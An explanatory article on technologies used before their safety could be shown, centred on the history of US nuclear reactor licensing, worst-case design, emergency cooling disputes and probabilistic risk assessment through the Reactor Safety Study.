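# Hazardous technologies deployed before their safety could be demonstrated

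## Why some technologies are used before their safety can be shown

People used nuclear reactors, jet airliners, deepwater oil wells, crewed spacecraft, X-rays, radium and computer-controlled radiotherapy before anyone could show with strong evidence that they were safe enough. Sometimes the builders were careless, but often that evidence could come only from years of use or from the accidents everyone hoped to avoid, so engineers and regulators relied on weaker evidence and learned the rest afterwards. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) now face a version of the same problem, and some have borrowed safety methods from the older industries.

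### What a safety demonstration consists of

A safety demonstration is evidence and argument, open to outside scrutiny, that a technology's risk in a stated use is below a stated level. It starts from a hazard. In a common position on reactor software published by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, regulators from several countries define a hazard as a potential source of harm. A tank of chlorine is a hazard even if it never leaks. Risk includes how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

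Engineers often multiply the probability of an accident by the number of deaths it would cause. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* gives the example of an operation with a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2% chance of another that kills one, so the expected toll is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07 deaths. The same article quotes a worst-case reactor meltdown with 50,000 deaths and a probability of 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), or 0.0005 expected deaths per reactor-year. The difficulty is the 10⁻⁸ figure, because nobody has ever observed that frequency.

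Someone must also set the acceptable level of risk, preferably before the results come in. *Safety Demonstration Process*, a text on novel technology, reduces the work to specifying adequate safety criteria and then providing arguments and evidence that the technology meets them. The regulators behind the common position want the operator and the regulator to agree at the start of a project on which evidence will count and how it will support the conclusion. They look for evidence about the product, the process that produced it and the competence of the staff. An argument then links this evidence to the claim. Finally, someone other than the builder must judge the demonstration. Energiforsk's *Safety demonstration plan guide* (2018), a handbook for nuclear plant projects, lists convincing the project's own people as one purpose of the demonstration and convincing reviewers and the regulating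 authority as another.

Assurance is the work of producing and checking grounds for confidence that a system is safe. One of its main products is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They insist that a safety case should grow with a system from early development to decommissioning. For example, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only one item in the argument. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case is used only to rubber-stamp a decision.

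A plant can be called safe because it survives every accident on a list (deterministic safety) or because accidents are rare enough (probabilistic safety). For reactors, the listed accidents are called design-basis accidents. According to its *Risk Assessment in Regulation*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traditionally asked what can go wrong and what the consequences are, and later also asked how likely the failure is. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Regulation Implementation Activities* says this added question lets the regulator consider more threats than the list contains and rank them by importance. The question is answered with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates the likelihood and severity of accidents from the chances that parts and people fail. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC called for more use of PRA to complement the deterministic approach and defence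 in depth, the practice of building successive layers of protection so that no single failure leads to harm.

Layers of safeguards multiply protection only if they fail independently. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in a thousand demands. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million demands. If one in a hundred failures of the first also disables the second, both fail together about ten times as often. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or defect disables several supposedly independent safeguards. A deterministic list of accidents or a probabilistic calculation can omit such a failure, because both depend on somebody having thought of it.

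### Four obstacles to the evidence

Some accidents are too rare to observe. Alvin Weinberg's *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) gives the example of an earthquake strong enough to destroy Hoover Dam and wash out parts of California's Imperial Valley. One can calculate its probability, but in practice nobody could watch dams for long enough to confirm the figure.

Some evidence of safety would require a test that nobody should run or that nobody will pay for. The German reactor specialist Wolf Häfele (1973) wrote in *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* that learning reactor safety by trial and error is unacceptable because the consequences of an error reach too far. Engineers therefore test the pressure vessel, control rods and pumps separately and infer how the whole plant would behave, which requires a prior idea of how the parts interact. Larger tests capture more of the interactions,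 but Häfele argued that the more a test depends on the particular circumstances of one big installation, the less it proves about any other. At the extreme, it shows only that one device worked at one time and place. According to *Society as a laboratory* (Krohn and Weyer, 1994), NASA saved money on testing by launching the Space Shuttle several times before confirming its reliability for crewed flight, and gave the astronauts ejection seats that it later removed.

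Harm can also take years to appear. In 1948, when the insecticide DDT was new, the American Medical Association warned that its chronic effects were "entirely unexplored". Researchers gradually found that DDT accumulates in the fat of women and female animals and passes to their newborns. Krohn and Weyer point out that a laboratory could not have determined these effects in advance, because nobody knew for certain what to look for or for how long.

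Safety analysis can also miss failures that no one has imagined. In 1975, workers using a candle to find leaks started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The previous year's large federal study of reactor accidents had not considered that burning cable insulation could start a major accident. According to Krohn and Weyer, when analysts reran simulations of the electrical safety systems to account for such a fire, they found unexpected deficiencies in almost all American reactors. More testing of the scenarios already on the list would not have revealed these deficiencies.

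A problem that Krohn and Weyer describe underlies all four. Testing a theory of how accidents happen requires accidents, which the theory is meant to prevent.

### Weinberg's trans-science

Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, called a question trans-scientific if it is a question of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer. His central example was the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. Analysts lay out plausible chains of failure, look up how often each component fails and calculate a total, which might be 10⁻⁷ per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted the result because nobody can prove that the analysts have found every way for the plant to fail, and because the number is too small to check directly. A direct check would mean building 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years, and at a rate of 10⁻⁷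 even that would produce only one accident on average.

His other example concerned low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the spontaneous mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setters then accepted for the public, would raise the rate by half of one per cent. Detecting a rise that small at the 95% confidence level would take about 8 billion mice. Raising the dose thirtyfold cuts the number to about 10 million, a reduction by a factor of very roughly thirty squared, so the number of mice needed rises steeply as the effect shrinks. Even a finding of no effect would not prove the dose harmless.

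A single safety problem can include both scientific and trans-scientific questions. Weinberg regarded it as settled science that a catastrophe would follow if every safety rod in a boiling water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, unless the plant had further counter-measures. Whether all the rods can ever fail together is trans-scientific. Experts agreed that the chance was extremely small, but disagreed on whether it was small enough to dismiss. Such disagreements affected reactor design. American engineers built containment shells, but until shortly before Weinberg wrote, Soviet pressurised water reactors had none. Soviet engineers held that the accident the shell was meant for was not credible, and that the shell would not help if the accident were severe enough.

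Weinberg's category is rather loose. It includes questions too expensive to answer, human behaviour too variable to predict, and choices of value, which are not questions of fact. In a letter to the same journal, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, Harvey Brooks wanted to separate questions that scientific institutions can never answer from those that exceed only present knowledge. The distinction matters in practice for hazardous technology. In the early 1970s, small-scale experiments in Idaho cast doubt on the emergency cooling systems of American reactors, and Weinberg himself thought further experiment and analysis could resolve that dispute. A regulator can reasonably demand such work before granting a licence, but demanding 10,000 years of operation amounts to refusing one.

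Weinberg favoured taking the remaining questions to adversary hearings, such as those before American reactor licensing boards, which had to find "reasonable assurance" of public health and safety. He thought cross-examination was a good way to make experts admit where their knowledge ended, though a poor way to establish scientific facts. He also saw a technical solution, which was to reduce the risk until the dispute no longer mattered. Reactor builders had done this by cutting routine emissions to a hundredth or less of the original limit. This approach helps less with catastrophes. Häfele granted that engineers could add safeguards until the calculated risk fell below any chosen number above zero, but argument about the "residual risk" would stay inconclusive. Both men advocated nuclear power, which makes their admission more credible than it would be from an opponent.

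### Deployment as an experiment on society

While Weinberg focused on hearings, the German sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer studied what happens after a technology is licensed. Running the technology does answer some of these questions. They argue that putting a new technology into service is an experiment outside the laboratory, because it produces knowledge that no one could have acquired otherwise. Science can tolerate a lot of error because laboratories contain the damage. An operating power station doesn't provide that containment, so the public suffers the damage when a theory turns out wrong.

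One objection to calling this an experiment is that nobody plans an accident in order to learn from it. Krohn and Weyer agree, but answer that people do choose the risk, based on a theory about what will happen. A harder objection, which they take from Brian Wynne, is that the assumptions being tested are often unstated and even unrecognised, so nobody learns when they fail. Krohn and Weyer define an experiment as having hypotheses, arrangements for observing effects and an organised research process. Reactors with incident reporting fit this definition fairly well, while decades of DDT spraying fit it badly, at least until scientists began to monitor the results. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* (2016) adds a difficulty about control, since a laboratory experimenter intervenes in a system from outside, and no one is outside a society that adopts a technology.

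In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Ibo van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental when there is too little operating experience to assess its benefits and risks straightforwardly. A new bridge of a known design is not experimental. After more than fifty years of use, nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects, but it still is with respect to waste that must stay isolated for up to 10,000 years. He argues that since society will experiment with such technologies anyway, it should do so deliberately and under rules. He adapted the requirements of three codes for research on human subjects (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American Common Rule) into sixteen conditions, grouped under four principles of medical ethics.

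| Principle | Van de Poel's conditions |
|---|---|
| Do no harm | No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits; monitoring, with attention to privacy; ability and willingness to adapt or stop; containment of risks; deliberate scaling up; flexibility and no lock-in; no loss of resilience |
| Do good | Reasonable expectation of social benefit; clear division of responsibilities |
| Respect autonomy | Informed subjects; approval by democratically legitimate bodies; influence of subjects over the experiment; ability of subjects to withdraw |
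| Justice | Exclusion, extra protection or particular benefit for vulnerable people; fair distribution of hazards and benefits; reversible harm or, failing that, compensation |

Van de Poel's conditions are weaker than the medical codes in one respect. The codes require that benefits outweigh risks, while he requires only a reasonable expectation of benefit, because weighing the two takes knowledge that is not yet available for an experimental technology. He treats the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and more as a framework for debate than as a checklist.

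The comparison with medicine is weakest on consent. A patient in a trial can refuse, but people downwind of a reactor are usually never asked. In 2007 a European expert group complained of citizens "routinely being enrolled without negotiation as experimental subjects". The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger had proposed informed consent as the main test in 1983, and they later suggested that a representative group could consent for people who cannot be identified individually. Van de Poel finds this unworkable. A meltdown threatens everyone nearby at once, so requiring individual consent would give each resident a veto, however large the benefit to the rest. The information a rational person would want before agreeing may also not exist. He proposes collective approval instead, with safeguards to stop a majority from sacrificing a few. This removes the individual veto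 but leaves much of the original complaint unanswered, because an elected body can approve a reactor on a resident's behalf, and the resident may then be able to withdraw only by moving house.

### The historical cases

Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, and Britain's Calder Hall station began supplying the public grid in 1956. Crewed spaceflight began with Yuri Gagarin's orbit in April 1961, and the Space Shuttle carried two astronauts on its first flight, in April 1981. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered scheduled passenger service in May 1952. Oil companies moved into more than 1,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico in the second half of the 1970s. Doctors were X-raying patients by early 1896, within weeks of Wilhelm Röntgen announcing his discovery of the rays. Physicians in Paris began treating skin disease with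 radium in 1901. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that relied on software for much of its protection, came on the market in late 1982.

People judged safety on different grounds in each case. Early reactor licensing relied on expert judgement about the worst accident a plant should withstand. Nuclear engineers and NASA later tried to calculate the probability of disaster. Confidence in the Comet depended largely on laboratory tests, which also provide evidence about the emergency equipment of deepwater wells. The decisive evidence came from records of injured people for X-rays and radium, and from accident reports for the Therac-25. Operating experience is the record of a technology's failures, near misses and hours without failure in real use. It accumulates only after deployment, and it is evidence for the safety of a new model only to the extent that the new model resembles the old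 one.

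## Early reactor licensing by worst-case design and expert judgement

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies in the United States. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency, to encourage the new industry and also protect the public from it. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), the AEC remained the main agency responsible for civilian reactor safety until 1975.

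When the AEC issued its first construction permits in the mid-1950s, no commercial reactor was running in the United States, so reviewers had no record of accidents or normal operation at such plants. They had experience with military and experimental reactors, the results of small experiments and their own engineering judgement. According to *The Commercial Demand is Born*, an account of the early industry, companies that wanted to build near large cities in the late 1950s had to identify every accident that could release unsafe amounts of radioactivity. They also had to show that their procedures made such accidents acceptably unlikely, and that containment and distance would protect the public if one happened anyway. The AEC's regulatory staff judged these arguments with help from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts who could object to a plant but couldn't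 refuse it a licence.

### Permission to build before proof of safety

The Fermi reactor, on the shore of Lake Erie about 35 miles from Detroit, led to a court case over how much proof of safety the law required. It was a fast breeder, which produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. In August 1956 the AEC gave the Power Reactor Development Company a provisional permit to build it, although the advisory committee had been noncommittal at best about its safety. Three labour unions objected. The AEC conceded that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a significant release, but it expected research to resolve the question before start-up.

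In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), a U.S. Supreme Court majority reversed an appeals court's ruling that the AEC needed the same safety finding before construction as before operation. For a construction permit, the AEC needed only enough information for reasonable assurance that a reactor of the general type proposed could run at the site without undue risk. The definitive finding could wait until the company applied to operate the plant. Justice William Brennan reasoned that reactors were changing fast and that engineers might solve existing problems while building the plant. He added that the company was building at its own risk and that the law forbade the AEC to consider the money already spent. Even with a licence, the company would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each.

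Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, dissented, arguing that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would be on its side, and that no agency wants to be the architect of a "white elephant". Brennan answered that the Court could not assume the AEC would exceed its powers. That settled the law, but Douglas was predicting how officials would behave under pressure, and the AEC's conduct over the next decade gave his prediction some support.

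### Estimates of the worst case

Reactor builders were asking for government insurance, so Congress wanted to know how bad an accident could be. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover, more than for any earlier hazard but too little for a severe reactor accident. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the possible damage in WASH-740, a report delivered in March 1957. They assumed a large release from a reactor with an electrical output of 100 to 200 megawatts, under highly unfavourable conditions. *Containing the Atom* (1992), one of the NRC's official histories, by J. Samuel Walker, gives their worst-case figures as 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

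The Brookhaven team was much less sure how likely this was. With so little operating experience to draw on, it could offer only an educated guess of between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor-year. Congress then added $500 million of government cover, bringing the total to $560 million, or 8% of the worst-case property damage.

In 1964, with the insurance law due to expire, the AEC asked Brookhaven to update its 1957 study. Some officials hoped for milder results because engineers had learned a great deal since then. But the new plants were larger and held more radioactive material, and the Brookhaven scientists refused to assume that unproven emergency systems would work. One early estimate was 45,000 deaths. The team soon decided to leave out casualty figures, but it still projected $17 billion in damage and contamination of 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometres.

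AEC officials tried to offset these figures by showing that a catastrophe was unlikely. A contractor, the Planning Research Corporation, examined 1,500 reactor-years of operation and could say with 95% confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor-year. Wellock (2021) points out in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that this rate would allow two major accidents a year among 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, which mixed failure data with judgement, put the probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶. The regulatory staff concluded that both estimates were useless.

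The AEC never published the update. It needed alarming figures to justify the insurance but feared that opponents of nuclear power would use them too. In June 1965 it sent Congress a two-page letter stating that the consequences could be "substantially more" than those in the 1957 report. Commissioner John Palfrey had argued for publication. He told his colleagues that they were treating the risk as small enough to impose on large populations but too large for manufacturers to bear. That August, when an opponent of a California plant asked for the study, Palfrey replied that no new report existed or was planned. The secrecy kept the public from examining the assumptions behind the AEC's confidence, though the NRC history concludes that engineers lost no vital insight.

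### The large pipe break, step by step

Since nobody could say how often reactors would fail, reviewers asked whether a plant could survive its design-basis accidents. The most demanding was a large loss of coolant. In the American designs that became standard, water carries heat away from the core. If the water escapes, control rods can stop the chain reaction almost at once, but the radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 7% of the reactor's heat output before shutdown. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, this is 210 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if nothing cools it.

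The analysis begins with a complete break in the largest pipe that carries cooling water to the core, so that water gushes from both ends. The pressure collapses and much of the water turns to steam. The plant therefore needs emergency pumps and tanks that can deliver water faster than it drains away, and a containment building large and strong enough to hold the steam. If the rules only required designers to plan for a smaller break, they could save money on all of these.

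The analyst then supposes that the plant loses grid power. The ordinary pumps stop, and the emergency pumps have no outside supply. The designer therefore has to provide on-site diesel generators that start automatically within seconds, and batteries for the instruments and controls.

The analyst also assumes that one active component (one that must start, move or switch) fails, choosing the one whose loss would do the most damage. Engineers call this the single-failure criterion. If the component is a diesel generator, every pump that depends on it stops as well. The designer must therefore install at least two sets of pumps, valves and generators, each able to cool the core alone, and keep them separate enough that a fault in one does not disable the other. According to Wellock, the AEC's draft design criteria of 1965 applied the rule to the systems that shut the reactor down. The 1967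 draft extended it to electric power, the removal of leftover heat and the cooling of the core and containment.

After all three failures, the remaining emergency cooling must still keep the core from melting, and the containment must hold any radioactive material that escapes from damaged fuel. Distance from towns reduces the dose from any leakage. The analyst never needs to know how probable the sequence is.

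Industry engineers thought parts of worst-case design were unrealistic. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry committee on safety research, complained in 1968 that pipes do not break instantly and completely. The regulatory staff replied that it could not rule such accidents out. The equipment the method required would also help in many milder accidents, whatever their cause, so its value didn't depend on a pipe ever breaking this way.

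Together these requirements formed defence in depth. The fuel pellets and the metal tubes that hold them, called cladding, retain much of the radioactive material. Around them are the steel pressure vessel and its pipes, then the containment building, then empty land. Duplicate cooling systems protect these barriers. During the 1960s power companies wanted sites closer to cities, and the AEC accepted better equipment in place of some of the distance. Herbert Kouts, who chaired the advisory committee, warned in 1964 that equipment used this way would have to be "extraordinarily reliable".

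Experts also used their judgement to decide which accidents a design could leave out. Until the mid-1960s, reactor experts did not design against a burst pressure vessel because they considered it impossible in practice. In 1965 David Okrent, a physicist on the advisory committee, asked what would happen if one burst, and a General Electric representative acknowledged that the containment could not withstand a complete break. A spokesman for one vessel manufacturer insisted that improvements had reduced the possibility "to zero". The committee approved the plant under review, Dresden II in rural Illinois, but called for better inspection and for designs that could survive a rupture. By 1968 it was satisfied with progress on manufacturing and inspection, but saw little progress on designs that could survive a rupture.

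### The containment dispute of 1966

Until 1966 the experts believed that containment would hold even if cooling failed completely and the core melted. This was plausible for small reactors. But the proposed Indian Point II plant in New York was three times as large as the unit already on its site, and manufacturers had not enlarged containment buildings in proportion. When the advisory committee reviewed Indian Point II and a third reactor at Dresden that summer, it saw that molten fuel might melt through the pressure vessel and then through the concrete floor of the containment. Engineers jokingly called this the China syndrome because the fuel would be moving down into the earth, as if toward China. The fuel might also set off a steam explosion or release explosive gases.

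Reviewers had treated emergency cooling and containment as separate layers of protection. It now appeared that a cooling failure might cause containment to fail too. Weinberg later recalled that experts could no longer call a disastrous release impossible and had to argue that it was sufficiently improbable. In his words, reactor safety became "'probabilistic,' not 'deterministic'". But the industry and its regulators had no reliable way to calculate the probability of such a release.

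The manufacturers had no proven method of stopping a molten core. Westinghouse proposed a water-cooled "core catcher" beneath the vessel but did not claim it was proven. General Electric relied on more emergency cooling and argued that the AEC should loosen containment requirements if the cooling was highly reliable. One of its executives mocked the agency's "almost mystical belief" in containment. Clifford Beck of the regulatory staff replied that General Electric did not recognise the value of independent safeguards of different kinds. A pump and a concrete wall are much less likely to share a defect than two identical pumps are.

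The advisory committee approved both plants with improved cooling and drafted a letter urging the AEC to find ways for a reactor to withstand a melted core. The commissioners feared public misunderstanding and persuaded the committee to withhold the letter while a task force studied the problem. William Ergen of Oak Ridge chaired the task force, which had six members from industry and five from AEC-funded laboratories and research institutions. He warned that this membership might make its report too optimistic.

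In October 1967 Ergen's group became the first official source to publicly acknowledge that a core melt could breach containment. It still concluded that "sufficient reliance" could be placed on existing types of emergency cooling, and recommended only a small effort on designs that might survive a melt. The regulatory staff and the advisory committee both thought this conclusion too confident. Meanwhile the AEC relaxed its draft design criteria. The 1965 draft had required containment to hold even if emergency cooling failed completely, but the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin".

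### The cooling tests and the hearings

Public safety now depended heavily on equipment that nobody had tested in a real loss-of-coolant accident. The AEC planned to test it at LOFT (Loss-of-Fluid Tests), a small reactor in Idaho where engineers would break a pipe on purpose. In the early 1960s it had hoped to have the reactor ready by 1965. Poor management, a redesign, stricter quality standards and tight budgets delayed the project, and by early 1970 officials did not expect the main tests before late 1974. The federal budget office had asked why spending on safety research should keep growing when the AEC was licensing reactors it had already judged safe.

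In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho first ran four smaller tests, using an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. High steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break without reaching the core.

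The model differed from a real plant in ways that may have exaggerated the problem. It had a single cooling loop, while commercial reactors had two to four, which gave the water other routes to the core. The tests therefore left open whether emergency cooling would fail in a full-sized reactor, but they showed that the methods engineers used to predict its performance had missed an important effect. The case for licensing large plants depended on those predictions.

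At about the same time, experiments at Oak Ridge cast doubt on the fuel cladding. Industry tests had indicated that hot fuel rods would swell by no more than 60%, but Oak Ridge researchers found swelling could exceed 100%, enough to obstruct the flow of cooling water. Manufacturers also claimed the cladding would not fail below 2,700°F, but at Oak Ridge it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at 1,950°F. If brittle cladding shattered, the core could collapse into a heap that water could not cool.

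Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, told the advisory committee in March 1971 that his staff doubted it could testify "with reasonable assurance" that the cooling systems in several plants under review were adequate. Five applications were ready for a decision and dozens more were waiting. At first the AEC kept the test results even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. After two members of that committee learned of the problem while visiting the Idaho site, the AEC's chairman informed the committee by letter. The committee released the letter, and in May the *Washington Post* described the tests on its front page. The initial secrecy was close to what Douglas had feared in 1961. The AEC did respond to the evidence by setting up a task force and warning of licensing delays, but it had strong reasons to hope the problem would turn out to be small.

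Public hearings on standards for emergency cooling opened in January 1972 and continued, with breaks, until July 1973. According to Wellock, opponents accused the AEC of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position. The hearings made public how much disagreement the official assurances had concealed. In December 1973 the AEC announced new requirements that limited the calculated cladding temperature to 2,200°F, well below the manufacturers' figure. LOFT ran its first loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core in December 1978, and the fuel stayed cooler than predicted. The engineers' confidence in emergency cooling had been at least partly justified, but the strongest evidence for it came after dozens of large reactors were already in service.

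### What the method covered and what it missed

Designing for a fixed list of accidents let designers in the 1950s and 1960s size a pump or a containment wall without the probability estimates then available, which were nearly worthless. The resulting margins also helped in accidents that nobody had foreseen. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a containment building designed for a large pipe break held most of the radioactive material from an accident that began with much smaller faults.

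But protection against a large break does not guarantee protection against a small one. A large break lets the pressure fall quickly, so low-pressure pumps can refill the vessel. After a small break, the pressure can stay too high for those pumps while the water slowly drains away. General Electric had argued in the 1960s that the AEC's list overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents. The single-failure criterion concerned equipment, so reviewers had little reason to examine what would happen if operators misread their instruments and switched off a working system.

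The accident at the Fermi reactor was an early example of a small fault that the safety analysis had not covered. In October 1966, two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies partly melted during a test in which operators were gradually raising the power. The operators shut the reactor down, and the accident did not seriously threaten the public. After months of searching, investigators found that two loose pieces of zirconium had blocked the flow of coolant. The builders had installed the pieces to reduce the effects of a core melt but had not shown them on the construction drawings.

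The single-failure criterion also offers limited protection against a shared defect. One such defect had disabled the relays that were supposed to trigger an emergency shutdown at a West German reactor. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the advisory committee, estimated that shutdown systems failed about once in a thousand demands. A typical reactor had a disturbance requiring shutdown about once a year, so a fleet of 1,000 reactors would average about one such failure a year. The design-basis list did not include a disturbance in which the shutdown system failed.

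The Fukushima Daiichi disaster in Japan later exposed the same weakness on a larger scale. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electrical grid. The running reactors shut down and the diesel generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 to 15 metres high reached the plant, whose owner had prepared for about 6 metres. Seawater flooded generators, switchgear and batteries, disabling equipment that was supposed to provide independent backup. Three cores melted. Hot zirconium cladding reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, which exploded and wrecked reactor buildings.

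According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Invaluable Reactor Safety Reference*, Okrent had already identified earthquake-induced floods before 1975 as one of four factors that protection against earthquakes must address. Fukushima's designers had considered tsunamis too, but the plant's defences depended on the wave height they chose. An analysis showing that the plant could withstand a 6-metre wave gave no assurance that its backup power would survive a higher one.

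## Calculated accident probabilities in nuclear power

In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts list every sequence of failures they can think of that ends in a damaged core, estimate how often each would happen and add up the results. They have to estimate, for example, how often a 14-metre wave will arrive or how often two pumps will fail together, which engineers who design against a fixed list of accidents never have to do.

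### A worked example

Suppose that a cooling pipe in a reactor breaks once in 1,000 years, and that either of two backup pumps can replace the lost water. Each pump fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the pumps fail independently, both fail in one of every 100 × 100 = 10,000 pipe breaks. The core therefore loses its cooling once in 1,000 × 10,000 = 10 million years, or 10⁻⁷ times per year.

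Now suppose that both pumps draw power from one switchboard, which fails once in 1,000 demands. The switchboard causes a tenth of each pump's failures, and faults in the pump itself, such as a motor that won't start, cause the rest. Both pumps fail if the switchboard fails (probability 0.001) or if each pump has its own fault (0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008). The total probability is about 1 in 1,000. The core now loses its cooling about once in a million years (10⁻⁶ per year), ten times as often as before, although each pump is as reliable as it was.

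The calculation also shows what to fix. A third pump on the same switchboard would hardly help, because the switchboard would still fail about once in 1,000 demands and stop all three. Giving each of the two pumps its own switchboard would make the accident about ten times rarer.

Real plants have thousands of parts, so analysts keep track of them with diagrams. An event tree starts with the broken pipe and branches at each safeguard, according to whether it works. A fault tree works back from a failure, such as the loss of both pumps, to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. If any one of several faults could cause the failure, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is a good approximation when they are small. If the failure requires all of the faults together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, which is valid only if the faults are independent.

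A fault tree shows a common cause of failure when the same switchboard appears beneath both pumps. Other common causes are harder to see. *WASH-1400*, an NRC history of the method (Bartel, 2016), gives the example of two pumps that fail because workers maintained both incorrectly.

The input numbers vary in quality. Plants have many pumps and test them regularly, so analysts can count failures, and 50 failures in 5,000 starts gives a probability of 1 in 100. Large pipes break so seldom that analysts have to borrow records from other industries or ask experts. Records of pumps failing together are also scarce, so analysts have little data for estimating the share of failures with a common cause, even though that share changes the answer tenfold in the example.

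### Estimates before there was a method

Reactor experts wanted to know the probability of a disaster long before they could calculate it. In 1950 the AEC's safety advisers were worried about the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford in Washington state. According to Wellock, they said that proof that the probability was only one in a million would dispel their concerns. In 1953 the statistics director of General Electric, which ran Hanford, proposed estimating the chance of each small malfunction or mistake in a chain leading to disaster, then combining them. Within eight months the company realised that it couldn't produce realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and Bartel adds that the statisticians and reactor engineers did not know each other's fields.

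Without a workable method, estimates varied enormously. The AEC polled experts for the 1957 Brookhaven report and put the chance of a major accident at around 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. Some experts refused to give a number because doing so would imply that one could be known. The two estimates made for the unpublished update in 1965 ranged from an upper limit of one in 500 down to 10⁻¹⁶, a factor of 20 trillion. Even the highest figure in the second estimate, 10⁻⁸, means one accident in 100 million reactor-years.

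Bell Labs developed fault trees in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme, and nuclear engineers soon borrowed them. The engineers at first used fault trees only to compare versions of a design, because failure data were scarce and the diagrams might omit something.

In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, criticised the choice of design-basis accidents as arbitrary and proposed analysing a whole range of accidents, each with a probability and a consequence. On a graph of probability against the amount of radioactive iodine released, he drew a line that no accident should exceed. If only average harm mattered, the line would allow a release ten times larger as long as it was ten times rarer. Farmer believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so his line required large releases to be rarer still. The line, known as the Farmer curve, gave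 designers a target, but they needed reliable probabilities to show that they had met it.

### The dispute over failed shutdowns

In the late 1960s, experts began to argue about how often an emergency shutdown would fail after a disturbance such as a loss of feedwater, the water that carries off the reactor's heat. General Electric put the chance at 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about one in 400 trillion. The AEC staff put it at 10⁻³, the same as Epler's estimate and about 400 billion times higher than General Electric's.

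Common-cause failure probably explains much of the gap. If five safeguards each fail independently once in a thousand demands, the probability that all five fail together is 10⁻¹⁵. Epler had allowed for an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect that could disable several safeguards at once. The defect in the West German relays had already shown that this could happen, which is hard to reconcile with odds of one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called General Electric's figure "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave estimates between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

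During this argument the AEC staff wrote down a numerical safety goal for the first time, though only informally. The goal was a probability of no more than 10⁻⁶ a year for a major accident, and no more than 10⁻⁷ for any single type of accident. With one disturbance a year, a shutdown system that failed once in 1,000 demands would miss the second target by a factor of 10,000. Confirming that a system met that target would have taken generations of operating experience, and the issue stayed open for another 15 years.

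### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked for the unpublished update of the Brookhaven report. The AEC refused but promised him a new study, which it first planned as a $200,000 job for a few employees. This became the Reactor Safety Study, also known by its document number, WASH-1400, and took three years, nearly 60 people and about $3 million. Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", but he recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead it. Rasmussen worked part-time, and Saul Levine of the AEC directed much of the day-to-day work.

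The team analysed two plants, Surry and Peach Bottom, one of each main American reactor type. It used event trees and fault trees together to find the sequences of events that could damage a core, and estimated the probability of each sequence from failure records and rates of human error. It then estimated how much radioactive material would escape, where the wind would carry it and how many people it would harm.

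AEC leaders expected the results to be reassuring. In May 1973, before he had done much fault-tree work, Rasmussen told them that the probability of a core melt with serious health effects was about one in a million. The August 1974 draft put the overall chance of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 reactors would have a core melt about every 17 years. The study also concluded that most of these accidents would do much less harm than people had feared.

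Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, rather than from a burst pressure vessel or the large pipe break around which the AEC had built its rules. The team also identified a complete loss of electrical power as an important danger, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. The draft had gaps, and a cable fire at Browns Ferry exposed one of them in 1975. The team added an estimate for such a fire to an appendix of the final report, which the NRC published that October.

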